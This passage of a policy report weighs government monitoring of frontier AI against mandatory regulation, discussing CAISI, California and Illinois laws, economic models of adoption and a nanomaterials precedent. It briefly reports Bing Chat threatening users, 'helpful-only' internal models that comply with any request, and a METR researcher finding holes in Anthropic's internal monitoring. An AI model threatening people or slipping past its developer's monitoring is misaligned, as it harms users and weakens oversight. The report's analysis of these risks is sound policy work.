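# Monitoring versus mandatory regulation of frontier AI in the short run

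## What governments choose between

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, including unreleased ones. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build most of these models. The same model that helps a software company find security holes or a student learn biology can also help an attacker find those holes or someone who wants a weapon learn the biology. Developers often cannot predict what a new model will be able to do until they have trained and tested it.

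A government that is unsure how dangerous frontier AI models are can study them, ask companies what they know, require companies to tell it, or limit what companies may build and release. Monitoring means gathering and analyzing information about a technology's risks without restricting the technology. A mandate is a legal duty to report, do, or refrain from doing something, with a penalty for failing to comply.

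### From research to restriction

The options run from those that ask nothing of a company to those that can stop its product. Government research sits at the mild end, because officials need nobody's permission to examine a model that anyone can obtain. In the United States this work falls mainly to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI assesses foreign models as well as American ones. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026 and which has an entry on the news page of NIST, is the kind of model it can study in this way. (An executive order renaming AI "super intelligence" across the government, whose effects inside NASA Dinner (2026), in *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself*, described, has since changed the unit's name. Its home page is now NIST's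 *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.)

Voluntary information-sharing goes a step further. A company gives the government information or access that no law requires, and it can stop if it dislikes the arrangement. According to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, leading companies work with the unit "on a voluntary basis" to evaluate their most capable models before deployment. Pre-release evaluation means testing a model for dangerous capabilities before it becomes available.

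A reporting requirement takes away that choice but usually keeps the information confidential. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their own internal use of frontier models (Kwon and Casper, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, 2026). A transparency requirement obliges a company to publish information. Illinois enacted one in July 2026 that requires large developers to post a safety framework for their frontier models (Illinois Senate GOP, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026). A regulator can receive details that would help a competitor or an attacker, while a public document lets researchers and journalists compare a company's conduct with its promises.

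The same Illinois law is the first in any US state to require outside audits of frontier developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From January 1, 2028, a frontier developer that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance annually, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor checks whether the company did what the law and its own framework require, which does not establish whether the model is safe.

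Restrictions limit the development or release of a model through licences, safety standards or orders to suspend it. In 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the decision to a struggle for influence among the president's advisers.

Monitoring and mandates can overlap. A reporting requirement is both, because the government gathers information without restricting the technology but can punish companies that fail to report. Someone who opposes AI "regulation" because they don't want officials deciding what companies may build may therefore accept a reporting requirement, while someone who objects to compliance costs, legal exposure or state power over private firms has reason to reject it.

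Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick supported checks on AI models as long as companies volunteered for them. Describing the new CAISI in May 2025, he said that people want to know "Has someone checked out this model?" and added "we're not going to regulate it", as quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Senator Ted Budd treated the government's capacity to monitor frontier AI as an aid to American competitiveness in a letter responding to reports that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its test findings (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He asked for publication to resume.

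### Why governments know less than developers

Much of what anyone knows about a frontier model comes from tests that its developer ran. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, says little of this information reaches officials. Companies keep a lot of it secret from competitors, and what they publish tends to circulate among specialists. Policymakers get infrequent briefings, which IFP calls "high-level and sanitized".

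The gap is widest for internal deployment, a developer's own use of a model it has not released. Once a model is on the market, regulators can learn about it from customers' complaints, researchers' tests and rivals' analysis, even if the company tells them nothing. Kwon and Casper observe that internal deployment produces no such signals. Internal configurations can also be riskier. Companies often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let an internal model read private code, launch training runs or direct other AI systems. Internal use is already extensive. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the AI-written share of the company's internal code at about 90%. Internal models also help to build their successors, so released products reflect decisions that nobody outside the company could examine.

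Legal powers do not automatically close this gap. A regulator normally establishes that an activity falls under its authority before demanding the details. Kwon and Casper argue that with internal models, the regulator would need details it cannot yet demand (how much computing power went into training, what the model can do, who uses it) to establish that authority. They contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site and see monitoring data in real time. Even with regular reports, readers cannot independently judge a company's summary of its own risks without the underlying test data.

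Governments also have few people who could interpret better information. CAISI had about $15 million in fiscal year 2026, a third of it from a loan. IFP estimates that the unit would need $26 million a year for a minimal version of its assigned work and $84 million for all of it. Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. Both IFP and Transformer want a larger CAISI, but its small size is not in dispute. At the end of September 2026, NIST listed six teams at CAISI, covering subjects from cyberattacks to chemistry and biology, and none was hiring.

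In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought a jump in models' ability to carry out large cyberattacks on their own. Experts had been warning for more than a year that models were approaching this point. According to IFP, the White House hurriedly assembled a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs into an impromptu meeting. Weeks after Mythos came out, the agency responsible for defending the country's critical infrastructure against cyberattack still had no access to it.

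### The timing problem

Governments that wait to learn more about frontier AI may find it harder to control. In the 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, David Collingridge, of Aston University in Britain, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can change its course easily but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are plain, firms and users have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. The second half of the dilemma is extreme for frontier AI, because a developer that has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) cannot recall the copies.

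Lawyers describe a related difficulty, the "pacing problem". Technology changes faster than legislatures, agencies and courts, so some rules are out of date and some new risks have no rules at all. In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, favours "soft law", meaning codes, standards and guidelines that set expectations without binding anyone. His case is only pragmatic, and he allows that soft law may be "the worst form of governance, except for all the others".

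Monitoring reduces the ignorance of the early years, and a government can begin it before deciding what to forbid. But it does not by itself prevent entrenchment, and a government that watches for too long will understand the problem well only when it can do little about it. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much time governments have to watch. Winter and Bullock propose that governments build their capacity before they restrict AI. *The Closing Window* (2026) emphasizes the deadline, arguing that governments should be ready to restrain development before anyone builds directly catastrophic systems and before AI can automate AI research. To know when either is near, governments would need mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks, along with protection for whistleblowers.

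The same paper acknowledges that research on how AI might cause catastrophe is at an early stage and that standard tests often miss important capabilities. A government could therefore receive every report on that list and still be unsure whether it was time for mandatory regulation.

### Proposals for monitoring, 2021 and 2024

The case for government monitoring of AI predates most of the laws and agreements now in force. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone, then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Jack Clark, of Anthropic, addressed Collingridge's dilemma, which holds that a technology's effects are hard to foresee early and hard to control later. They argued that the first problem was more tractable than governments assumed. They noted that facial recognition and synthetic video had been researched for over a decade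 before legislators became concerned about them, and that officials could have followed that progress in published papers and test scores. Research on "scaling laws", which relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it, suggested that some future progress was predictable too.

Whittlestone and Clark distinguished measurement, which reduces uncertainty about a particular question, from monitoring, which repeats the measurement over time to detect changes. They proposed that governments watch deployed systems for harm and track research for new capabilities. Their model for watching deployed systems was a 2019 study in which NIST tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found that many performed unequally across demographic groups. They wanted such tests to run continuously. To track research, they suggested counting publications, following scores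 on standard tests and estimating the computing power behind major results, since heavy use of computing power could reveal early who was about to build a highly capable system.

They wanted governments to own the core of this work, partly so that the state would gain its own technical staff. They thought the most likely failure was a measurement office producing findings no policymaker needed. To avoid this, they proposed starting with small pilot projects that answered a specific policy demand.

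Whittlestone and Clark expected monitoring to speed up regulation where it was necessary and to allow earlier interventions with "a lighter touch than regulation". In a footnote, they ruled out access to company information beyond what an ordinary customer could get, although they allowed for companies to share news of security threats in confidence. This limit excludes almost all internal deployment from monitoring.

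They predicted that without such a programme, new deployments would take policymakers by surprise and lead to hurried, ill-informed lawmaking. The scramble over Mythos fits the first half of that prediction. It is an imperfect test because the United States had already adopted part of the remedy in 2023, when it set up the AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor. That effort lacked the scale, and in places the access, to prevent the surprise.

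In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) looked beyond what customers can see and asked what internal information developers should disclose. They sorted this information by commercial sensitivity and proposed a different set of recipients for each category.

| Kind of information | Examples | Who would receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Current and upcoming training runs, data, computing power, expected uses | Government only |
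| Risks and harms | Results of safety tests, incidents and near misses, signs of dangerous capabilities | Government, other participating developers, independent experts |
| Mitigations | Safeguards against misuse, methods for making models behave as intended, security and screening of staff | Government, other participating developers, independent experts |

Near misses were included because existing databases of AI incidents recorded only harm that had already happened. The experts would come from universities and civil society and would advise officials on fields where the government lacked knowledge, such as biosecurity.

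Developers had reasons to refuse, since a report might leak trade secrets, damage a company's reputation or supply evidence for a lawsuit. A company that reported alone would bear risks that its rivals avoided. Kolt and colleagues proposed several protections. Incident reports would describe the dangerous use but omit the model's design. Other developers and the experts could receive anonymised versions, while trusted officials would see the names. Companies would receive information from others only if they contributed their own, and they might pay a deposit, refunded if they took part in good faith. Some of these protections are limited. The paper acknowledges that, with so few frontier developers, a reader may guess which one wrote an anonymous report. A technique for making a model safer may also reveal how the company makes it more capable.

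The scheme could run on voluntary commitments or under a statute, and the contents of the reports would be much the same either way. A statute could add legal protection for companies that report candidly, money for the agency that reads the reports, and penalties for false or careless reports. But Kolt and colleagues warned that a company obliged to disclose its safety tests might run fewer rigorous ones. They left open whether reports should be due a fixed number of days before release or whenever a model crossed some threshold of capability or risk.

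Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, found that neither SB 53 nor the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI specified what a company should disclose about the models it uses internally. They proposed that companies disclose details such as how long a model runs without human steering and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Companies would publish general summaries and give the sensitive parts to regulators or trusted outsiders. As an example of what access can add to a written account, they described how a researcher from METR, an independent evaluator, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

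The first question about any such arrangement, voluntary or compulsory, is what the government learned from it that it could not have read in a company's announcement. The next questions are whether the government could check what it was told, through its own tests, the underlying data or an independent auditor, and whether it could act in time, which depends on authority as much as speed. CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before the export controls took it offline, yet according to Transformer the results seem to have had little influence on the decision, and neither federal officials nor the companies are legally obliged to heed CAISI's findings.

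## The proposal to build government capacity before restricting AI

In *Radical Optionality* (2026), Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI propose that governments hold off on heavy regulation of AI while they learn to regulate it well. Governments would collect information, hire experts and write flexible laws now, so that they could respond competently if AI turned out to be dangerous. Most of the individual measures are modest, but the proposal is "radical" in the effort it calls for. Winter and Bullock want governments to spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on preparation, even on measures with a 95% chance of achieving nothing.

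They make four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that someone will develop "transformative AI" within ten years, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what good and harm they will bring, or how best to govern them.
3. A technology with large military uses will inevitably need some government oversight.
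4. Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they cannot wait until transformative AI exists.

Winter and Bullock leave the first assumption for others to defend. Their argument depends mostly on the fourth. If a government could recruit scarce experts and set up secure testing in a month, it would lose little by waiting until trouble appeared. They add that institutions tend to react late to anything that grows exponentially. In early 2020 some epidemiologists dismissed COVID-19 as less common than flu, and for over a decade the International Energy Agency kept predicting that the growth of solar power would level off.

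### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, a libertarian writer, defends "permissionless innovation", the view that people should be free to develop new technology without asking the government first. According to Winter and Bullock, he wants the government to respond to AI by enforcing existing laws and helping industry regulate itself through voluntary standards. This is close to the soft law that Marchant favours.

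They concede a good deal to this view. They write that by making nuclear power so expensive, regulation has probably caused hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution that nuclear power could have prevented. They also think the US government's hands-off treatment of the early internet looks better in hindsight than the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a home-taping law that the personal computer soon made obsolete.

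But nobody wants a free market in nuclear weapons, and they expect transformative AI to have military uses that may matter as much. Like Whittlestone and Clark, they also warn that an unprepared government may rush through bad laws, which should worry libertarians most.

A libertarian can agree that some technologies need rules and still deny that frontier AI needs them yet, so the comparison with nuclear weapons proves less than it seems to. The fourth assumption is a better answer to Thierer, because a government that waits for proof may then need years before it can act.

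Thierer's side also worries that officials with new powers will look for occasions to use them. Winter and Bullock call this a legitimate concern and rely on elected politicians to supervise the agencies. They respond similarly to proposals to leave most of the work to private regulators. Somebody has to license those regulators, and a group of companies that agrees on safety standards cannot force a company that breaks the agreement to follow them.

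### The precautionary principle

Other people want strict rules, such as a ban on some AI research or a licensing system like the one for new medicines, before anyone has proved the danger. Many appeal to the precautionary principle, which in its strictest form forbids anything that might endanger the public until whoever wants to do it has shown that it is safe. Winter and Bullock reject that version because it ignores the harm that regulation can do. They object less to milder versions, such as the European Union's, that consider the downsides of both acting and failing to act.

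Extinction is a harder case because, if one outcome is infinitely bad, even a tiny chance of it outweighs any ordinary benefit. They accept this logic but doubt that it tells governments what to do about AI. Authoritarian states might continue the research if democracies stopped, and a powerful AI might itself prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. Because the stakes are enormous on both sides, they fall back on the rule of thumb that new technologies have usually done more good than harm. But that record is weak evidence about extinction, because only societies that survived their technologies can look back on them.

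Some people support early rules without making pessimistic assumptions about technology, because they trust regulators to foresee problems. Winter and Bullock answer that governments have been "terrible" at predicting technology and that a regulatory system is hard to change once it is in place. They also think an international ban on frontier development has no realistic chance of becoming law soon, and argue that even people who want one should therefore support preparation in the meantime.

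### What governments would do

The proposal includes compulsory measures alongside the voluntary ones.

| Measure | What it would involve | Would it bind companies? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and transparency requirements | Sensitive information goes to a federal agency, the rest to the public | Yes |
| Audits | Independent or government auditors check a company's safety policies and whether it follows them | Yes |
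| Whistleblower protections | Employees may report serious dangers even where nobody has broken a law | Yes |
| Information-sharing | Antitrust exemptions for developers that share safety information; secure channels between agencies and with allies | No |
| Flexible rules | Agencies update legal definitions; some rules take effect only after a set trigger | Once a rule applies |
| Government testing | Congress gives CAISI a legal basis, more money and a wider mandate | Not by itself |
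| Security standards | Voluntary standards to protect model weights and research secrets from theft | Only as a condition of federal grants or contracts |
| Hiring | Better pay, faster recruitment, a reserve of private experts for emergencies | No |
| Restraint on pre-emption | Congress leaves state AI laws alone until it has decided on federal policy | State duties stay in force |

The advice on definitions comes from a Californian example. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost under $6 million. California would have needed a new statute to correct the threshold, while an agency could have changed its own definition much faster.

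Winter and Bullock deliberately leave wider emergency powers out of their proposal. Such powers would let a president act quickly against a dangerous system, but a president could also use them against political enemies. Winter and Bullock cite the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which the government seemed to them to be misusing powers meant for wartime and foreign adversaries.

### Is the burden negligible?

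Winter and Bullock say their measures would impose "only negligible burdens on AI companies". The only figure they give is for reporting. They estimate that a rule the Commerce Department proposed and later abandoned would have required about five companies to each send the government one email every few months. When the department asked for comments, no company objected to the basic idea, although OpenAI and Anthropic wanted changes to what they would report and how often.

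Most of the work in sending the email is preparing its contents, including test results and a description of how the company protects its model weights. A developer that already runs the tests and writes them up has little extra to do. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) makes this point about a similar list of duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already publicly promised to do the most demanding things on that list, such as risk assessments.

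Audits cost more, but probably not enough to matter to the companies that would need them. The Illinois audit requirement applies only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so even a $5 million audit would take less than 1% of a covered company's revenue.

Lawsuits are a more serious worry. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies against putting dangers in writing. They therefore want the law to require documentation, and they argue that a company will be more careful if it expects a court to read its files. They may be right, but a duty that works by making companies fear liability is not a negligible burden. It could also discourage rigorous testing, as Kolt and colleagues warned.

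Winter and Bullock concede that reporting duties could harm innovation if they became too onerous, that audits are "not quite as light-touch" as reports, and that careless whistleblower rules could help employees leave with trade secrets. Their claim is therefore about well-designed rules, and they give no measured compliance costs. "Negligible" is probably accurate for the financial cost of confidential reports from the few companies that build frontier models, but applying it to the whole package assumes that legislators will draft the rules well.

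### The option value of waiting

In finance, an option is the right to buy or sell something later at a price agreed today. Its owner can wait for news and decline to trade if the news is bad. Economists apply the idea to any investment a firm cannot undo. A firm that invests now gives up the chance to learn more first, so it should generally demand more than a small expected profit before it commits.

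*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models how companies decide when to deploy AI. It distinguishes waiting, which keeps a company's options open but builds no capability, from running a small pilot, which costs money but helps the company learn. Radical optionality is a pilot in this sense, since the government pays for expertise and information before deciding whether to restrict anything.

The option argument supports delaying restriction because laws are hard to repeal, but it also supports delaying release because nobody can recall a model's weights after publication. A postponed decision is a real option only if the holder has a credible right to act later, a limit on the possible losses and an actual decision to make when the time comes. A government that monitors AI may lack the first two. Winter and Bullock observe that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. They use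 the figure to argue against overriding state laws, but it also casts doubt on whether Congress would promptly pass a restriction once monitoring had shown the need for one.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a technology has a 10% chance (p = 0.1) of being dangerous, in which case it will do harm worth 300 (H). Restricting it now prevents all the harm but gives up benefits worth 20. Doing nothing results in an average harm of 30 (0.1 × 300).

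Monitoring costs 1 (m). If the technology is dangerous, a share s of the harm comes before anyone can respond. With probability d the government finds the danger and acts, which costs 10 and prevents the rest. If it fails, the remaining harm follows too. So:

Expected cost of monitoring = m + p[sH + 10d + (1 − d)(1 − s)H]

| Chance of finding the danger and acting (d) | Expected cost if 10% of the harm comes early | Expected cost if 50% comes early |
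|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 24.5 | 27.5 |
| 0.50 | 18.0 | 24.0 |
| 0.80 | 10.2 | 19.8 |

Restriction has a loss of 20 however much of the harm comes early. When a tenth of the harm comes early, monitoring has a smaller loss if d, the probability that the government detects a danger, exceeds about 0.42. When half of the harm comes early, d must exceed about 0.79. When more than 60% comes early, even a government that detects every danger would do better to restrict at once.

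The value of d depends on more than good tests. The tests have to detect the danger, officials have to understand the results, someone with authority has to decide, and the order has to take effect. If each of these four steps succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others, d is 0.41, which is slightly too low even in the favourable case.

The answer also depends on the other numbers. If the burden of monitoring were 5 instead of 1, the lower threshold would rise from 0.42 to 0.58, so the dispute over compliance costs matters somewhat. At a 5% chance of danger, the burden of restriction exceeds the harm it is likely to prevent. At 20%, monitoring needs a d of 0.79 to match restriction if little of the harm comes early, and cannot match it if half does.

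The example also favors restriction by assuming that it works perfectly. If development moved abroad, as Winter and Bullock fear, restriction would stop only part of the harm. If it stopped less than two-thirds, it would be worse than doing nothing.

Climate economists face a similar choice, because emissions are largely irreversible and knowledge of their effects improves over time. In a simplified exercise in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting is better when scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but early action is better when learning is slow and a tipping point may be near.

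### What economists have proved about learning and harm

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, asked how fast an economy should adopt a technology that raises growth but may have disastrous uses. In their model, each sector chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. With probability μ, a disaster is coming, and if so, it arrives at random at an average rate λ. It then damages every sector that uses the new technology, and the damage is greater the more the technology has improved. With probability η, a sector cannot switch back to the old one.

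Each year without a disaster makes people a little more confident that none is coming, so μ, the probability they assign to one, falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ). A sector should adopt the technology once the extra output it gains today exceeds μλη times the loss it would suffer if disaster struck and it could not switch back.

From this they prove that adoption should be gradual, typically starting slowly and speeding up later. They also prove that if a technology's potential damage exceeds its benefits, then after a certain date, the faster it improves, the more slowly society should adopt it. This is because the potential damage grows along with the technology, and a short delay sacrifices little compared with the large eventual gains. When the potential damage is small, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

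In their numerical example, the initial chance of disaster is 20%, a disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half the sectors cannot switch back. Under these assumptions, a technology that adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth should take about 40 years to reach every sector, and one that adds 1.8 points should take almost 60. Under their formula, no sector adopts the 0.6-point technology for roughly the first 18 years.

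These figures are not a timetable for AI, because they depend on how slowly people in the model learn about the risk. Two years without a disaster lower the estimated risk only from 20% to about 18%, and twenty years lower it to about 8%. If testing could reveal the same information sooner, society could adopt the technology sooner. The model also deals with the use of a technology across the economy, whereas much of the worry about frontier AI is about what developers build and use internally.

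Acemoglu and Lensman do not recommend monitoring alone. Private firms bear only part of the damage they might cause, so they adopt the technology too quickly. A tax that varied by sector could correct this exactly. Where that is impractical, the government could temporarily ban the technology only in the sectors where it might do the most harm. Either policy requires officials to know roughly where the harms would fall, which monitoring could help them learn.

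In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns about a technology's harms as time passes, whether or not anyone uses it. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning". Gans changes this one assumption so that harms become visible only in use, as the effect of chatbots on students' motivation might, and often reaches the opposite advice.

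Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, would do damage of 5 per period if it proved harmful, and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. Without any chance to learn, adoption is worthwhile only if the probability of harm is below 20%. If full adoption in the first period reveals the truth and people can then stop, it is worthwhile up to about 32%, because the trial may lead to a second period of safe benefits. (The general formula in the January 2024 draft contains a sign error. The 32% follows from the draft's own payoff equation.)

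The result changes if people cannot stop using AI. Gans compares first-period adoption with what a planner would choose if there were nothing to learn. An "optimistic" planner would adopt AI on present evidence, and a "pessimistic" one would not.

| How society learns | If it can reverse adoption | If it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| From use | Adopt faster | Optimists slow down; pessimists may speed up |
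| In the lab | No change | Optimists slow down; pessimists do not change |

Pre-release evaluation is a way of learning in the lab, and incident reports are a way of learning from use. Gans thinks lab tests will miss harms that depend on how people change their behaviour, but he considers better lab tests a promising policy aim because they may be the cheapest way to learn. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* recommends small experiments while the damage is still easy to limit, rather than a pause. This makes sense for harms to schools or jobs, but it is poor advice about a catastrophe because the government would be learning from the event it wanted to prevent.

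In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine both kinds of learning. In their model, a firm may know more than the regulator about the dangers of its technology, and it gains more from success or suffers less from failure than society does. They prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case result from an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how far the firm may scale up in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. The regulator only has to stop the firm from going too fast, because if the firm chooses to go slower than the cap, its caution benefits society at least as much as it benefits the firm. An adaptive speed limit is also the only policy with this worst-case result that the regulator would never later have a reason to abandon.

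The cap is a restriction from the first day, although it might start too high to slow anyone down. It works only if the regulator can measure how far the firm has scaled up. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the cap should be and who should enforce it, and they suspect that governments may still be some distance from needing one.

### How much evidence to demand

When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, he said that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Several members of Congress had urged the veto, arguing that there was little evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. In the same year, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers argued that governments should require a high standard of evidence for the risks before adopting "highly committal" policies.

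Casper and colleagues reply that this standard can prevent governments from ever getting the evidence. Companies decide what outsiders learn. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began to threaten some of its users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and industry pays for much of their work. A good safety record can mislead as well. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it, and engineers' warnings went unheeded partly because of those successes. This example is a problem for the economists' models, which treat every period without an accident as evidence of safety.

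The tobacco and fossil fuel industries spent decades asking for more proof, and Casper and colleagues see the same tactic in some arguments about AI. They complain that an article calling for evidence-based policy did not disclose the industry ties of five of its seventeen authors. The comparison with tobacco is limited because epidemiologists already had strong evidence that smoking caused cancer by 1965, when a doctor told Congress that it should not act without "reasonably positive evidence". Nobody has comparable evidence that frontier AI will cause a catastrophe. The history of these industries shows that people can abuse a demand for evidence, but not that the demand is unreasonable here.

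More usefully, they distinguish between two kinds of rule. "Substantive" regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, while "process" regulation governs how developers go about their work, for example by making them register a model or document its risks. Ignorance can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because they produce the missing knowledge.

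Casper and colleagues list 15 such measures, from incident reporting to whistleblower protection. In February 2025, by their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of them, while Britain and the United States had each adopted one, a government institute to study AI. (California, New York and Illinois have since passed disclosure laws.)

An opponent might fear that reports will lead to tighter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that any such rules would come about because the information persuaded people, and that a democracy should not protect itself from information. This is a fair reply to someone who objects only to premature regulation, but it will be less reassuring to a company that expects officials to misread its reports.

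The two camps disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Bommasani and his co-authors set their high standard for highly committal policy, and a duty to register a model is not highly committal. They also called for registries and incident reporting, but did not say whether the law should require them. Winter and Bullock make nearly the same distinction, with information duties now and restrictions later.

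### The case for restricting sooner

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Koh and Sanguanmoo judge with hindsight that this was premature, because later systems had not done significant harm and people had learned a great deal from building them. That evidence covers only systems from the three years after the letter, and supporters of a pause are mostly worried about stronger ones.

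The critics' best argument is that there may not be enough time to build capacity first. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants to start with transparency laws, which would supply the evidence for stricter rules later. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* calls this "dangerously naive" given his own forecast that powerful AI is one or two years away. The same objection applies to Winter and Bullock, who assume that capacity takes years to build and that transformative AI may arrive within ten years. Their plan has time to work if it arrives in eight years, but not if it arrives in two, because the government would still be hiring staff.

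Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may at some point stop being enough, and that governments would then need substantive rules. They add that any government that restricts AI will do it better with trained staff and good information. This second point holds up well, since a pause needs inspectors who can tell whether a company has paused. But someone who expects danger within two years can accept it and still want restrictions while governments build capacity.

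The benefit of extra time also depends on how it is used. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, modelled proposals to slow down the most advanced developers, including one from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to cap the risk of catastrophe at about 1% per company per month. The model separates the danger of having a powerful system in use from the danger of building a stronger one. A pause removes the second danger while it lasts but not the first. Safety research lowers both, but nobody has measured how much difference a month of it makes.

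Gan's scenario uses the AI Futures Project's judgement that development at full speed would take 18 months and carry a 75% chance of catastrophe. It assumes a developer could delay for 12 months before a rival catches up. The developer could first put all its computing power into safety research, then repeat the original development path. Because computing power keeps growing, repeating the path would take a smaller share of it, and the developer could use the rest for more safety research.

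Gan finds that this could cut the risk to 8%, at a cost of 13% of the value of five years of AI services, if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to meet both the cap on risk and the limit on delay. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy could meet both.

These numbers are based on one group's guesses, and Gan presents them as a scenario. They still give supporters of a pause a reason to think that a year's delay could be worthwhile. But a regulator would find it hard to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe, because someone outside the company would first have to estimate it.

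### Bottlenecks and resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, doubt that events will move so fast. They sort opinions about AI by whether people take seriously its potential to transform society, and whether they take seriously the obstacles between a capable model and a changed society. They think many AI executives recognise the potential but neglect the obstacles. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take both seriously, and expect AI to transform society at a pace that depends more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what models can do. Two of them had already compared AI with electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*.

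If they are right, less of the harm will come before governments can respond, which favours monitoring in the worked example. How much this helps depends on the type of harm. A hospital may need years to reorganise its work around AI, but a criminal can use a model to find a security hole in the meantime. The hurried official response to Claude Mythos suggests that, at least for cyberattacks, defenders may adapt more slowly than attackers.

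Kapoor and colleagues want serious institutional reform despite the bottlenecks, and they call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm, the most neglected defence against AI risks. Unlike monitoring or restriction, resilience reduces the harm itself. If better defences cut H from 300 to 150 in the example, the expected harm would fall from 30 to 15. Restriction at a cost of 20 would then no longer be worthwhile, even if the government's monitoring never found anything.

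## Nanomaterials: voluntary reporting and the rules that followed

In 2008 the United States invited makers of engineered nanomaterials, another technology whose dangers were uncertain, to report what they knew about their products. It made reporting mandatory in 2017.

Engineered nanomaterials are substances that companies make in pieces roughly 1 to 100 nanometres across. A human hair is 80,000 to 100,000 nanometres wide. Substances can behave differently at that size. For example, gold turns red or purple, and many particles become more reactive. In the 2000s, therefore, nobody could assume that a nanomaterial was safe because its ordinary form was.

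### Britain's eleven submissions

Britain had started sixteen months before the United States. Its environment department, Defra, said after a public consultation that it had "very little evidence" on the risks (Defra, 2006), so it could not tell whether existing controls covered nanomaterials or what further controls they might need. In September 2006 it opened a two-year scheme in which companies and universities could report the physical and toxic properties of the materials they worked with. The minister, Lord Rooker, said wide participation was critical, according to Chemistry World's *UK Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs launches voluntary reporting scheme*. The Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering (2006) told Defra that the scheme could be useful but could not replace government-funded research into the risks, which they wanted to begin immediately.

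By April 2007 Defra had six submissions and believed companies were preparing more (Bergeson, 2007, *Few Submissions Made Under UK's Voluntary Reporting Scheme*). A year later it had nine. Defra then recommended stating the scheme's aims and data requirements more clearly, and helped pay for a telephone survey to learn more about the companies and researchers in the field. The last count, from late 2008, was eleven submissions, nine from industry and two from universities.

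### The American programme

The Toxic Substances Control Act already required companies to notify the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before manufacturing a new chemical. But EPA defines a chemical by its molecules, regardless of particle size. Carbon nanotubes therefore counted as new, while a nanoscale version of a chemical already on the market did not, so its maker did not have to notify EPA. EPA designed the Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program largely to learn about these nanoscale versions of existing chemicals.

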